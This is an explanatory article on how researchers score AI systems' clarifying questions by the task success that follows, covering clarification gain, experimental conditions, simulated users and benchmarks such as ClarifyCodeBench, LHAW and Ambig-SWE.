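# Scoring clarifying questions by the task success they produce

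## What it means to score a question by its result

People often give AI systems incomplete requests. Someone who types "book a flight to London" has not mentioned a budget, a departure time or whether a stopover is acceptable. The system can guess, or it can ask the user before it acts. A clarifying question asks for something the request leaves open. A task is underspecified when the request omits a detail that the correct result depends on, or leaves that detail open to several readings. Researchers who build such systems need to know which questions are worth asking. They can judge a question by reading it, or they can let the system use the answer and measure how much the finished work improves, whether that work is a program, a list of search results or a reply to a factual query.

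### From the request to the score

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of coding tasks with details removed, includes a request for a program that takes two positive integers, A and B, and must "output the square of A + B". That can mean (A+B)² or A²+B. With A = 3 and B = 4, the first reading gives 49 and the second gives 13. The two results always differ for positive integers, so a program written for the wrong reading fails every test.

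The *asker* is the model or module that writes the question, such as "Do you want the square of the whole sum, or the square of A with B added?" The *user* answers it. Experiments often replace the person with a simulated user, a program that is usually a language model with access to the full request. The *solver* receives the request, the question and the answer, and writes the program. It may be the same model as the asker. The *task metric* turns the output into a number. Here, a program counts as a success if it passes all of its hidden tests. For a search engine, the metric could be nDCG, which scores a ranked list from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to relevant documents nearer the top.

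Only the program gets a score, yet the experimenter wants to know about the question, which came two steps earlier. The way to get from one to the other is to run the solver without the exchange as well and subtract. In the *hidden condition* the solver gets the underspecified request and no answers. In the *clarified condition* it gets the same request plus the questions asked and their answers. The **clarification gain** is the difference in expected success:

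gain = E[success | request, question, answer] − E[success | request]

The E stands for an average over repeated runs, because a language model may write a different program each time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the solver reads the request as (A+B)² in 80% of runs and as A²+B in the other 20%. Once it has the user's answer, it implements the intended reading in 90% of runs, whichever reading that is.

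| What the user wants (invented figures) | Success, hidden | Success, clarified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A²+B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| (A+B)² | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For the user who wants A²+B, the solver usually picks the wrong reading, and asking the question corrects most of the runs. The same question hardly helps with the other user, because the solver was already mostly right. Asking what to name the variables would gain nothing with either user, since no test depends on the names. A confusing reply could make the gain negative.

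### Scores that look only at the question

Most other ways of grading a clarifying question never run the task. The most common is to ask people. Raters can notice things that a test result doesn't show, such as bad wording or a question that a user would find tiresome. But their ratings of helpfulness are predictions about the result, and they can be wrong. In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had people rank clarifying questions for a search system from five sources. The human-written questions came last, and a set that a language model had generated at varying degrees of randomness came first. The researchers then fed questions and answers to BM25, a keyword-based search method. The human-written questions with human answers reached an nDCG of 0.246 over the first ten results, against 0.214 for the top-rated set with simulated answers. With simulated answers, the human-written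 questions dropped to 0.215. The reversal therefore probably comes more from who wrote the answers than from who wrote the questions, and rating the questions alone could not have shown this.

Another approach compares the asker's questions with a list prepared in advance. For ClarifyCodeBench, annotators deleted details from complete programming tasks and wrote one key question, with its answer, for each deletion. A judge model then decides whether the asker has asked one of these questions, and Fang and colleagues give more credit for early matches. Matching shows which missing detail the asker overlooked, even when the solver produced the right program by luck. It doesn't measure how much knowing the detail improves task success, so the A + B question would earn full marks whether the gain was 0.70 or 0.10. It also gives no credit for a sensible question that isn't on the list.

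The third family of scores measures uncertainty. Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over many possible results and zero when it puts all of it on one. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) defines a question's expected information gain as the drop in entropy averaged over the answers the user might give. In *CLAIM* (2026), a recent application, several language models answer the query and a clustering step groups their answers by meaning. The method repeats this with a simulated user's reply added, then keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. Matching and clarification gain both need some kind of reference, but this approach doesn't require knowing the correct result, so it can be used at the moment of asking.

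But a solver can become more certain of a wrong answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which concerns reasoning steps rather than questions to users, states as a formal result that a fall in entropy does not by itself imply that the valid answers have become more probable. Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues compared guessing an animal, worth 1 point when right, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, with the same penalty per question. An asker that weighs the points should keep asking for longer in the medical case, and theirs did. A rule based only on confidence stops at the same confidence level in both cases.

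*Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these scores with a measured result. The researchers had a language model play a student taking an exam on a textbook chapter, knowing only a set of questions and their answers. They scored each question by how much its presence raised the exam mark. That score had almost no correlation with expected information gain (−0.022) or with a model's rating of the question's relevance (0.097). Its correlation with how useful human participants found the questions was 0.321, moderate at best. Study questions differ from clarifying questions, and the researchers estimated information gain rather crudely, from the first token of the correct answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a question that looks informative will improve the outcome.

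### Before the answer and after it

An asker has to choose its question before it gets the reply. In the A + B example, suppose it estimates that 80% of users want (A+B)². The expected gain from asking is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.22. The actual gain, once the user replies, is either 0.10 or 0.70.

Decision theory has a standard formula for the value expected in advance, which Dong and colleagues take from work of the 1960s by Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard. Write *b* for the system's present belief about what the user wants, V(*b*) for the expected utility of the best action under that belief, and *b*ᵧ for the belief after answer *y*. The value of question *q* is

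VoI(*q*) = Σᵧ p(*y* | *q*, *b*) · V(*b*ᵧ) − V(*b*)

and the system should ask only if this exceeds the cost of bothering the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) spells out a consequence: if the answer changes neither the system's belief, nor what it has authorization to do, nor the value of its possible actions, the question cannot have positive value as information.

If asking carries no penalty, a perfectly consistent decision-maker never does worse on average by getting an answer, because it can always ignore the answer. Real solvers might do worse, and the probabilities in the formula are a model's estimates. A high expected value is therefore a forecast, which can be checked by measuring the actual gain after the answer.

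Computing the realised gain requires knowing the right result. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, compute it for question answering, using probabilities instead of passes and failures. They take the log-probability a language model gives the correct answer when it has the user's reply, and subtract the log-probability it gives when only the reply is removed. They use the difference as a reward for training an asker, and keep the scoring model frozen during training. If the model being trained also did the scoring, the reward for the same reply would drift as that model changed.

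### Rao and Daumé's ranking

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) introduced expected value to the study of clarifying questions. In its example, a forum user wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the user can answer it and the answer will probably matter. Asking for the make of the wifi card is poor because no likely answer would help. Asking whether the user runs one exact version and kernel is also poor, because the likely reply is "no" and the helper would learn little from it.

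They turned this into a score, the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI(*q*ᵢ | *p*) = Σⱼ P(*a*ⱼ | *p*, *q*ᵢ) · U(*p* + *a*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the post, *q*ᵢ a candidate question and *a*ⱼ a possible answer. P is the probability of getting that answer after asking that question about the post, and U is the utility of the post with the answer added. The sum weights each utility by the probability of its answer.

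Rao and Daumé estimated both P and U from 77,097 triples of post, question and answer taken from three StackExchange help forums. For each post, they used Lucene, a search program, to retrieve the ten most similar posts, including the original. The questions people had asked on those posts became the candidate questions, and the posters' replies or edits became the candidate answers. One neural network read the post and a question and produced a numerical representation of the expected answer. A candidate answer counted as probable if it was close to that representation and the question it had originally answered was similar to the one being considered. A second network estimated the utility as a number between 0 and 1. For its training, they labelled the post's own question and answer 1 and the nine pairs from other posts 0. They call these labels noisy because a question from another post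 may also be a good one.

Utility in this formula therefore means something like "how complete the post now looks", and nobody tested whether the answers led to a working fix on an Ubuntu machine. The formula also doesn't subtract the value of the bare post as a baseline. This does little harm when ranking questions on one post, because if the answer probabilities sum to one, the subtraction would lower every candidate's score equally. But without it, an asker cannot use the score to decide whether to ask at all, which is why the clarification gain includes the subtraction.

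Rao and Daumé returned to human judgement to test the ranking. Ten experts, working in pairs, marked the best question and all the acceptable ones for 500 posts. In 27.7% of cases, at least one expert in the pair had marked the method's top choice as best, against 25.2% for a comparable network without the expected-value structure and 17.5% for a random order. Perhaps more telling is how little the experts agreed on which question was best. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.15, compared with 0.58 for which questions were acceptable. Rao and Daumé close by asking how to measure performance on this task automatically.

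### What makes the measurement hard

Running the task is one way to score a question by its result, and it avoids disagreement over which question is best. But the score then also depends on the solver. If a solver receives the A + B question and its answer but still implements the intended reading in only half its runs, the gain for the A²+B user falls from 0.70 to 0.30, although the question is the same. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced their simulated student with a larger model and kept the questions and answers fixed. The exam score rose from 62.0 to 71.0 in microbiology and fell from 41.4 to 17.3 in chemistry.

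The measured gain also depends on chance, because the solver's output varies from run to run. With ten runs in each condition of the invented example, the standard error of the gain (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.16. A gain of 0.70 is much larger than that, but a true gain of 0.10 is smaller, so an experimenter could easily measure it as zero or a loss.

Published gains in task success are often fairly small. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that discards questions whose possible answers would not change the program's behaviour. On ClarifyCodeBench with GPT-5.5, the method's F1, which combines the share of key questions found with the share of questions that were on target, was 42.39%, against 25.51% for the best rival. Its pass@1, the share of tasks whose first generated program passes all tests, was 64.63%, against 64.02% for the best rival on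 that score. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method led by about 13 points in F1 and 1.22 points in pass@1. The benchmark has 419 underspecified tasks, so the GPT-5.5 lead in pass@1 amounts to two or three programs. A lead that small could be due to chance. It could also arise because the solver doesn't use good answers well, or because it would have guessed most of the missing details anyway, since a question cannot improve the result by more than the missing detail had worsened it.

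## Building the tasks and the conditions to compare

The information an experimenter leaves out of a request limits how much a clarifying question can improve the result. Requests that real people left incomplete are difficult to use because nobody knows for certain what the complete versions would have contained. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for not testing on the naturally vague bug reports in their source collection. Researchers therefore tend to start with a complete request whose result a test can check, remove part of it, and keep the removed text so that a simulated user can supply it.

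### Removing the information

In the simplest method, used for ClarifyCodeBench, an annotator deletes a phrase or a sentence by hand. The rest of the request keeps its original wording, and the deleted text serves as the answer to the question the asker should ask. This is slow, and the remaining text can sound odd. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) gives an example in which a language model did the deleting, but a person could make the same mistake. The original request wants all the values in a spreadsheet "horizontally centered in their cells". With "horizontally centered" deleted, the agent has to make sure that all values "are in their cells". Such an odd sentence shows that something is missing, so an asker may seem better at spotting gaps than it would be with a real user. Deletion can also leave a sensible request for something else. Without its age limits, a request to find all users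 aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users, which an agent can carry out perfectly and still fail the test.

Having a model summarise the request is much faster. For Ambig-SWE, GPT-4o was instructed to summarise 500 software fault reports (issues) so abstractly that a coding agent could not solve the issue from the summary. The summaries read smoothly, but the experimenter no longer controls exactly which details are removed, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues needed another model pass to list what each summary had left out. On average, only about 18% of an issue's words reappeared in its summary. Naturally vague issues contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault than the summaries did, so a summary may leave out more than users usually do.

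However, a solver can sometimes infer a missing requirement without asking. In one issue about two-digit years in dates, the model Qwen 3 Coder guessed the requirement correctly from internet standards it recalled, so there was little to gain from asking about it.

The remaining method removes chosen categories of information. In the study behind *CLARITI*, a model trained to ask questions, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 label which of six kinds of information each issue contained, such as error messages or software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote the issue without a random selection of them. This lets an experimenter compare kinds of missing detail and vary how much is missing. But the categories overlap, since an error message may also reveal what the program should have done. The instructions also let GPT-5 keep a vague description of an error where removing every mention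 would sound unnatural. Because a category counted as removed may still be partly present, it is worth reading a sample of the rewrites, as the researchers did with 50.

Any of these methods can accidentally remove an interface name. If the hidden tests call a function `sort_by_id` and the edited request no longer mentions that name, a correct program with a different function name fails every test. If the user's answer happens to restore the name, success jumps, and the experimenter credits the question with clarifying the user's intention when it only recovered a name the tests required. For *ClarEval*, a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) had to correct mismatched function names before scoring programs written from the ambiguous versions. It is safer to leave function names, file paths and output formats unchanged when editing the request, unless they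 are the detail under study.

### Four conditions

Besides the hidden and clarified conditions, a good experiment has two more. In the full condition the solver gets the complete request from the start. In the annotated condition it gets the underspecified request plus the key questions and their correct answers, written by annotators, so the asker plays no part. Subtracting one score from another isolates different things:

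| Difference in success | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full − hidden | The damage done by removing the information |
| Clarified − hidden | The clarification gain from this asker, user and solver together |
| Annotated − hidden | The gain when the right questions and answers are supplied |
| Annotated − clarified | The loss from imperfect questions or replies |
| Full − annotated | The loss that remains although the solver has the answers |

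The damage splits exactly into three of these parts:

full − hidden = (clarified − hidden) + (annotated − clarified) + (full − annotated)

In an invented example, the hidden, clarified, annotated and full conditions score 20%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Removing the information lowers the score by 40 points. The asker recovers 20 of them, and better questions or replies might recover another 10. The last 10 are lost even with the annotators' answers, perhaps because the solver uses answers badly or the annotators forgot a detail. These differences can also be negative. For example, the clarified score can exceed the annotated one if the asker thinks of a useful question that isn't on the annotators' list.

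The subtraction only works if the conditions differ in nothing except the information, which is hard to arrange. In Ambig-SWE, the prompt for the full condition also included developers' discussion of the issue. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which the full prompt did not list separately, so a solver that asked good questions could learn something the full request lacked. The clarified condition also told the agent that details were missing, and this warning might change how carefully it works even if it learns nothing. One remedy is to add a control in which the agent gets the same warning and may ask the same questions, but the user always replies "I don't know". Comparing this control with the clarified condition shows what the answers contributed. All conditions should also use the same tasks, the same solver and the same limit on working steps.

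### Two percentages for one gain

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare as they stand, so researchers often turn them into percentages. In the CLARITI study, the solver resolved 22.4% of 250 issues in the hidden condition, 36.8% in the clarified condition and 41.6% in the full condition. One way to normalise is to divide the clarified score by the full score:

share of the full score = 36.8 / 41.6 = 88%

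Another is to divide the gain by the whole gap between hidden and full:

gap recovered = (36.8 − 22.4) / (41.6 − 22.4) = 14.4 / 19.2 = 75%

In whole issues, removing the information cost a net 48 solutions and asking won back 36 of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues quote the 88%. That figure is correct, but it gives credit for issues the solver would have resolved without any questions. Never asking already earns 22.4 / 41.6 = 54%. If H, C and F are the hidden, clarified and full scores, the two percentages are related by

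C/F = H/F + (1 − H/F) × gap recovered

so the share of the full score is close to 100% whenever H is close to F, however poor the questions are. Had the solver scored 40% both with and without answers, the share would have been 96% and the gap recovered zero.

Gap recovered is the better measure of what asking achieved, but it becomes unreliable when the gap is small. On 20 LHAW tasks where the missing detail hardly mattered, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 95% with the full request, 100% with the detail removed, and 95% when it could ask a simulated user about the missing detail. Gap recovered is therefore −5 divided by −5, or 100%, even though the model solved one task fewer when it could ask than when it couldn't.

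The two percentages are also easy to confuse. The Ambig-SWE paper describes the same figure, up to 80%, once as a share of performance in the full condition and once as a share of the performance gap. Anyone publishing a result should give all three raw scores and the number of tasks, so readers can work out either percentage.

### LHAW: checking that the missing detail matters

LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) removes information by category and tests whether the removal does any harm. Pu and colleagues at Scale AI applied it to three collections of long tasks: MCP-Atlas, in which an agent must choose and call the right software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software issues. They first discarded tasks that were too hard even with complete instructions. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, they kept a task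 only if each of three reference models succeeded at least once in three attempts. Complete success was too rare in TheAgentCompany to use this rule, so they kept the 13 tasks on which the models reached at least half of the checkpoints (partial goals) on average.

A language model then splits each request into short segments and labels each one as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or background context. It gives every segment 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning how badly a wrong value would hurt, and again for guessability. These combine into a ranking:

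priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent cannot work it out. The name of an input file gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder's contents.

Next, the model rewrites the request to hide one or more segments, either by deleting them or by making them less specific. In one task, the colour code #87CEEB becomes "a specific shade of blue" under the vague strategy and "an appropriate color" under the generic one. Gemini 3 Flash tried each variant of TheAgentCompany tasks three times. It succeeded at least once on 29.6% of the variants with deleted segments, 27.5% of those with generic wording and 19.2% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads an agent to guess wrongly but confidently, while an agent may notice when the detail is missing.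 The benchmark they released uses only deletion, of one or two segments.

Criticality and guessability are a model's predictions, so the final step is to run agents on the rewritten tasks and see what happens. The researchers sort each variant by how its runs end:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs reach different combinations of checkpoints.
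- **Benign:** every run succeeds, so the agent evidently didn't need the detail.
- **New task:** every run fails in the same way, and a judge model finds that the agent did what the rewritten request asked. The researchers throw these variants out.

Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 came out as outcome-critical, 54 as divergent, 15 as benign and 18 as new tasks.

This is a much better check than asking a model whether a detail looks important, but three runs per variant are few. An agent that solves a variant one time in five will still fail all three runs with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the variant is then classed as outcome-critical. Reusing those three runs as the hidden condition would give a score that is too low, because the sorting selected unlucky runs. Fresh runs avoid this. The labels also depend on the solver. On the 31 SWE-Bench Pro variants classed as outcome-critical,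 GPT-5.2 never succeeded without a user to ask, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them in at least one of three attempts.

The released set has 285 variants. Averaged over the models tested, the share solved at least once in three attempts was as follows, with the two percentages worked out from the rounded averages:

| Benchmark | Full | Hidden | User available | Share of full score | Gap recovered |
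|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 76% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 56% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 87% | 33% |

SWE-Bench Pro has the best result as a share of the full score, but asking recovered far more of the gap on MCP-Atlas. The size of the gap depends partly on how many variants of each class Pu and colleagues chose to include. Half of the MCP-Atlas variants are outcome-critical, compared with 31 in 100 for SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on MCP-Atlas was concentrated in the outcome-critical variants, as it should be. Access to the user raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 14% to 70% on those variants. On the 20 benign variants, it raised the score from 90% to 100%, a difference of two tasks.

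The models differed widely in how often they asked the user questions. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, averaging 1.73 questions each time, and Sonnet asked in 73%, averaging 1.11. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and stayed at 79%.

Gemini 3 Flash is an accidental control in the SWE-Bench Pro results because it never asked a question, even when it could. With the ability to ask, its success rate fell from 73% to 72%, but its average checkpoint score rose from 43.5% to 50.5%. Answers can't have caused that rise. When the researchers gave agents the ability to ask, they also added a warning that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Either this warning or chance raised the score, and both could have contributed to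 the gains of the models that did ask.

### How much of the gap comes from the editing?

ClarEval reports a far steeper fall. GPT-4o rewrote programming problems by removing the goal, removing constraints or replacing precise terms with vague ones. The same model then tried to solve them. It passed the tests on 89.02% of problems once the ambiguity was resolved, but on 8.94% when it had only the ambiguous request. Li and colleagues conclude that clarification is "a prerequisite for correctness".

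GPT-4o reached 89.02% when the researchers supplied the missing information directly, so the difference of 80 points is the room available for clarification, not a gain that any asker achieved. Much of that room was built into the tasks. For the missing-goal version, the rewriting prompt required a problem whose code "cannot be written correctly without asking". In the benchmark's example, a request to add up the even numbers in a list becomes "Write a function to process them." A solver could pass only by luck or by recognising a well-known problem. A score near zero on such requests confirms that the edit worked, but it is almost no evidence of how GPT-4o would handle the omissions of ordinary users.

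The results for the vague-term versions are more puzzling. The model was told to keep the logic and make only the language imprecise, for instance by writing "organize" for "sort". Yet success was lowest on these versions, at 6.71%, against 9.76% with the goal missing and 10.37% with constraints missing. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that vague language is the hardest kind of ambiguity. The result would also be expected if the rewriting had damaged something else the tests rely on, such as a data type. As a control, the experimenter could have the same model reword each problem while keeping every detail, then run the solver on the reworded problems. Any drop from the original score would be due to the rewriting itself, and the experimenter could subtract it.

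The researchers checked that the requests sound natural. Two experts rated 50 of them at 4.12 out of 5 and real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow at 4.25, without knowing which were which. But a request can sound natural and still leave out much more than most users would.

LHAW's results suggest that removing more of a request increases the gain from clarifying questions. On MCP-Atlas variants with one segment removed, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 60.5% without a user to ask and 73.7% with one, a gain of 13.2 points. With two segments removed, it went from 38.7% to 80.6%, a gain of 41.9 points. The gain tripled, although the final scores were fairly close. The tasks in the two groups differ, so this isn't a clean experiment. Still, anyone who reported only the gain could make the same agent's questions look three times as valuable by removing more of the request.

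### Who decides whether to ask

Many agents can choose whether to ask. It is then tempting to compare the tasks on which the agent asked with those on which it didn't, but the agent's choice depends on the task, so the two groups were different to begin with. Take 100 invented tasks, half of them easy and half hard because a crucial detail is missing:

| Invented tasks | Number | Success without asking | Success after asking | Tasks on which the agent asks |
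|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 40 |

On the tasks where the agent asked, answers raised its success rate by 32 points, from 24% to (10 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.50) / 50 = 56%. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it succeeded (40 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.10) / 50 = 66% of the time. Comparing the two groups therefore suggests that asking lowers success by 10 points. The comparison gets the sign wrong because the agent mostly asks about tasks it would otherwise fail.

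The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the issues on which it had obtained the locations of the files to change, and 37.9% of the rest. File locations may well be useful, but the model obtained them on only 9% of issues and chose when to ask, so perhaps it asked when a file location was all it lacked. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations (52.4%) than without them (55.4%). Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to its habit of searching the code again anyway, but a difference in which issues it asked about could produce the same figures.

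The experimenter therefore has to control whether the agent asks questions. The most direct way is to run every task twice, once with no chance to ask and once with asking required. Ambig-SWE's main comparison works like this, although Qwen 3 Coder kept skipping the questions until the researchers added a separate step in which it could only ask questions. Requiring the agent to ask measures the value of all its questions, including those it would not have asked if given the choice.

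The alternative is to assign only the opportunity to ask, as in LHAW, and to average success over all tasks, including those where the agent doesn't ask. In the invented example, success is 45% when the agent cannot ask and 61% when it can, a gain of 16 points. The agent asks on half the tasks, so dividing 16 by 0.5 recovers the 32-point gain on the tasks where it asked. That division is valid only if having the opportunity changes nothing when the agent doesn't ask, and the checkpoint score of Gemini 3 Flash is a reason to doubt this. This comparison also measures both whether the agent chooses to ask and how good its questions are. When Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, it had asked in 11% of its runs, so the result is little evidence of how good its questions would have been in the others.

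## Who answers the question and who judges the result

An agent's success after asking a question also depends on the reply. Li and colleagues, who reward an asker when the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, tested this by changing only the simulated user. Some of their queries about financial tables don't specify a period. In one, the user meant the first to the second quarter, and the asker asked about the period. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model playing the user, replied "From Q1 to Q2", while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, given the same information, replied "Fiscal Year 2019". In a manual check of eight cases, the 7B model's replies matched the user's intention every time and the 3B model's only once.

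The final answers also got worse, with F1 (here, word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1) falling from 0.795 with GPT-4o as the user to 0.783 with the 7B model and 0.677 with the 3B model. Some of that drop probably comes from training, because the user's replies also determined the asker's reward. With the 3B model as the user, the asker asked a question for only 46% of the ambiguous queries, compared with 87% with GPT-4o.

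### Four sources of answers

The simplest way to answer clarifying questions is from a stored list, such as the deleted phrases that Fang and colleagues kept for ClarifyCodeBench. Every asker that asks a key question then gets the same correct information. But the list covers only the questions the annotators thought of, and something has to decide whether the asker's wording matches one of them. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on question answering, GPT-4o decides, returning the stored answer if the two questions mean the same thing and "irrelevant" if they don't.

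A language model given the full request can also answer questions nobody foresaw. The coding experiments with Ambig-SWE and CLARITI used this method. However, the model may say too much or make something up.

Some researchers add a persona, an instruction about how to answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has six, including a user who is precise, one who contradicts himself, one who gets facts wrong and one who refuses to answer. Personas help show what makes an asker fail, but an average over all six is a poor guide to ordinary use unless real users come in the same proportions. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) used personas for questions about supply chains and had one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play the asker, the user and the judge. They watched 20 trial dialogues and corrected the simulated user's instructions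 before the main test. This was a sensible precaution, but it can't rule out that the model understands its own questions unusually well or rates its own work unusually highly.

The last source of answers is real people. They are expensive to recruit, and a person who gets the same question from ten askers can't answer each one as if hearing it for the first time.

### Rules for a simulated user

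The most important rule is that the simulated user should answer only what it is asked. If it volunteers everything, "Can you give more details?" recovers the whole request, and a carefully chosen question can't do better. *When and What to Ask* (2026) therefore forbids the simulated user to offer extra information. Li and colleagues also limit it to one piece of information in under 20 words, and it must reply to a request for "more details" by asking what specifically the asker needs. In one of their examples, the query is about an operating loss carryforward in a table covering two years. When asked "Could you provide more context?", the simulated user restated the query, and the model answered 131,028. When asked "Which period are you asking about?", it gave the date, and the model gave the correct figure, 73,260.

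How narrowly a simulated user should read a question is a matter of judgement. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a strict rule under which the simulated user answers "any requirements for your meal?" with only the single detail that precisely matches the question, even if others are close. Most people with a nut allergy would surely mention it if asked this. Scoring with such a strict simulated user may therefore undervalue broad questions that work well with real people.

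Models don't always follow such rules either. The simulated user in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) had instructions to give one detail at a time. The researchers had another model check 667 of its answers to each of two trained assistants. Two or more hidden details appeared in 31% of the answers to one assistant and 20% of the answers to the other. Only 1% and 3% of the details stated were on topics the assistant hadn't asked about. The researchers conclude that the assistants got most of their information by asking for it. That seems fair, but a question about a topic sometimes drew out more than one detail.

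The simulated user should also stay within the information it has and not hand over the solution. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) sets the task of writing a formal specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The simulated developer may use at most three sentences and may not write Lean code or copy from the reference specification. Without that restriction, an asker could request the finished text, and the gain would come from copying. Inventing details causes the opposite error, because it can make a reasonable question look harmful. If the full request doesn't mention a file format and the simulated user makes one up, the solver may follow it and fail a test it would otherwise have passed.

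Finally, the simulated user needs a truthful way to say that it has no answer. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database request to "list the top earners", which leaves open both how many people to list and what counts as earnings. If an annotator had noticed only the first gap, a question about whether earnings include bonuses would get the reply "irrelevant", although the result depends on it. The question would waste a turn, and the solver might conclude that bonuses don't matter. In ClarEval, Li and colleagues use a more polite reply for unmatched questions: "I don't have specific requirements for that; please follow standard best practices." If the hidden tests do require something specific, this reply is false, and it encourages the solver to guess.

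A clarifying question may go unanswered because the user doesn't know, the user doesn't mind, or the benchmark has no stored answer. A fairer design would pass questions without a stored answer to a model that has the full request, and let it reply "I don't know" when the request doesn't contain the answer. Researchers could then count these replies and read a sample of the questions that led to them.

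Even truthful users can make a test easier or harder. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) compares answerers that all stay consistent with a puzzle's constraints. The cooperative answerer picks the answer that most directly reduces uncertainty, while the adversarial one keeps as many outcomes open as possible. The test was strictly easier with the cooperative answerer.

### A generic question as a control

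An experimenter can detect an overgenerous simulated user by adding a condition in which the asker is replaced with one fixed sentence, such as "Can you give more details?". The solver, the tasks and the simulated user stay the same. The earlier control, in which the user always replies "I don't know", removes the information from the answers. This one keeps the answers and removes the skill from the question. With invented success rates, the comparison might look like this:

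| Simulated user (invented figures) | Hidden | Generic question | Asker's own questions | Gain over hidden | Gain over generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers everything | 30% | 68% | 70% | 40 points | 2 points |
| Answers only what was asked | 30% | 33% | 55% | 25 points | 22 points |

The asker's clarification gain is larger with the first user, but any message would have produced nearly all of it. With the second user, 22 of the 25 points depend on what the asker chose to ask.

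Ghoroghchian and colleagues propose a related check that needs no judge model. They divide the simulated user into a matcher, which decides which missing details a question asked about, and a responder, which reveals them. The matcher can leak details by crediting a question with ones it didn't ask about, and the responder can leak them by revealing more than the matcher credited. To test the matcher, they show the asker the request from a different, randomly chosen task, then put its questions to the simulated user of the original task. If the matcher credits these questions with many of the missing details, it is probably too lenient.

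A high score on either control can also have an innocent explanation. They show mathematically that the share of details found this way equals the undeserved credit plus the share that a perfect simulated user would also have credited. For example, "Which year?" may be a good question for nearly every request about a set of financial tables. A high score is therefore a reason to read the dialogues before blaming the simulated user.

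### Can the user answer?

A question is answerable if the user has the knowledge to answer it. In the CLARITI study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the difficulty of asking questions that are both answerable and useful. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the reply may not help a programmer much. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might lead a programmer to the fault, but a typical user wouldn't know it. The best questions tend to ask for something specific that the user can see or copy, such as the software version or the stack trace (the list of function calls printed when a program crashes).

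The researchers measured answerability by having GPT-5 compare each question with the shortened and full versions of the software issue. A question counts as answerable if only the full version contains the information it asks for, redundant if the shortened version already contains it, and unanswerable if neither does. On average, only 37% of the questions GPT-5 asked about an issue were answerable.

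That figure probably understates what people could answer, because the full issue is only a stand-in for the user's knowledge. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 nano asked whether the spaces also appeared in the HTML output. The judge labelled the question unanswerable, though a real user could have checked the web page. The full issue can also overstate what users know, since some bug reports contain technical details that most users could never supply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They matter for task success because the simulated user draws on the same text. A question that would prompt a real user to check something useful produces no information in the experiment, so its measured gain is zero.

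### Simulated answers and human ones

Simulated answers can look as good as human ones and still lead to different results. For AGENT-CQ, Siro and colleagues had people compare 200 pairs of answers to clarifying questions for a search engine, with one simulated and one human answer in each pair. The raters preferred the overall quality of the simulated answer in 41.8% of pairs and the human answer in 39.9%, with the rest tied. But for the same human-written questions, the human answers produced better search results. The simulated answers were longer, averaging 13 words against 8. Siro and colleagues suggest that people reuse more words from their original query, which helps a keyword search.

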